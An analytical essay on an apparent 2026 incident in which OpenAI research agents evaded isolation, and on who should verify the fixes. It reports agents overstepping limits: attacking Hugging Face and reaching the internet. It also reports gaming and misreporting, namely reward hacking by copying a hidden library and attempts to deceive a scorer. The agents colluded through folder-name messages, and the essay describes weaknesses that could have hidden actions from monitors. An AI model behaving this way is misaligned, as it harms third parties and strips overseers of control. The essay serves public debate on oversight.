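The investigators found that some agents had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. About 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, left messages in a shared software store by writing them into folder names. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They had already worked out how to generate the answers, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI's scorer did not check the transcripts. The investigators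 concluded that the agents had attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

OpenAI's own report puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online. This difference affects the repair, because hiding the solutions better would do little to stop an agent that already has the answer and is trying to deceive the scorer. Outsiders can therefore correct a diagnosis without helping to design the repair.

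OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions for the investigation. These left out how the behaviour arose in training, how to address it, and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could examine. It could also redact non-public information, although METR says that, apart from exceptions it notes, this removed nothing important to its conclusions. The investigators couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had also closed to its own researchers. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on agents running on GPT‑5.6 Sol to analyse them, and the same model had powered about 5 per cent of the attackers. The investigators acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some editing decisions. An air accident authority doesn't need an invitation because it works under a legal mandate.

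Only OpenAI looked for the origin in training. It found records of agents being rewarded for similar conduct. One agent, asked to recreate a hidden software library, found a way into where the original was stored, copied it and earned a positive reward. This kind of cheating and probing of the surrounding systems both became more common during the training runs behind the main model. OpenAI also believes that training agents to cooperate through an official tool taught them to improvise their own channels. A researcher had mentioned the cooperation training to METR, but following up was outside the agreed scope.

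These are trends within training runs, so they leave the same doubt as the goblin investigation. To settle such questions, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models, question staff and search the training data, The Decoder reports. It adds that experiments with parts of the training data removed would help. That is far more access than an outside body needs to stop a test or judge a repaired model.

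### Who decided that the repair was enough

OpenAI chose and made all the changes itself. It restricted network access, moved risky code into stronger isolation and extended monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and evaluation. It also announced changes to training, including more safety material in pretraining, reward signals that penalise unsafe conduct, and thresholds for intervening when misbehaviour appears during reinforcement learning. Outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate the main findings. An internal group of safety leaders and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board reviewed the remedies.

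The company's earlier decisions are a reason to want a further check. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to agents using the software store as a message board and a way into the network. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July the company found that agents had gained administrator control of the store. It closed the routes it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July, but by the next day agents had reached the internet by another route. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

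To order a halt on 27 June, an outside body would have needed to know only that agents were getting around their isolation, not how the models were trained. But someone would have had to tell it. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the importance of the message board even in early July, so a duty to report serious incidents might not have produced a report in time. The AI Act might not have helped either, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market, and a research model drove most of the attack.

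OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT‑6 Astra, in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test, based on the incident, of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT‑5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a related behaviour before the release, and Astra did worse than GPT‑5.6 Sol. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in 29.2 per cent of the institute's simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT‑5.6 Sol.

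Both results can be right. The tests posed different situations, and Astra may have succeeded more often partly because it is more skilled. The institute had also switched off OpenAI's usual safeguards, and it noted that the model's awareness of the simulation could have influenced its behaviour. Still, a body that relied only on the developer's test would have concluded that the problem was gone. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

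On 20 September another research model got around its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but the run did not stop until about two and a half hours later. OpenAI's August plan told staff to pause an activity if they could not dismiss an alarm within 30 minutes.

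OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. It had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, repaired the weaknesses they found and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began (ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes its statement). OpenAI chose the test itself and decided that it had passed. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood disclosed further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes. Reviewers who have already found the weaknesses can verify such repairs with modest effort,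 but they need a right to return.

### Withholding GPT‑6.1 Astra

OpenAI dealt with a fault in GPT‑6.1 Astra by shelving the model in late September. It was less lazy than its predecessor but worse at staying within its authorisation. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that anything involving safety and alignment has a trade-off. OpenAI's study of the Hugging Face incident had found that agents allowed to work for longer were more likely to join the message board.

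OpenAI could withhold the model knowing only that it did worse than its predecessor on conduct that mattered. An outside body with the same test results could have made the same decision. Users kept using GPT‑6 Astra with whatever faults it had, including any that the British tests had exposed.

The decision is good evidence for the developer's side of the argument, because OpenAI gave up a planned release just before its developer conference, though no regulator had ordered it to. But OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and decided how much to publish. A company under more pressure could decide differently with the same test results.

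OpenAI released the successor, GPT‑6.2 Astra, on 17 November, nearly two months after shelving GPT‑6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was then raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and that its rival Anthropic was days from its stock market debut. An outside body with the power to accept or reject the model could have asked for all three Astra models to be put through the tests that GPT‑6.1 had failed, along with the British institute's simulations. It could then have refused the release if GPT‑6.2 did worse than the model already in use, and left OpenAI to work out why.
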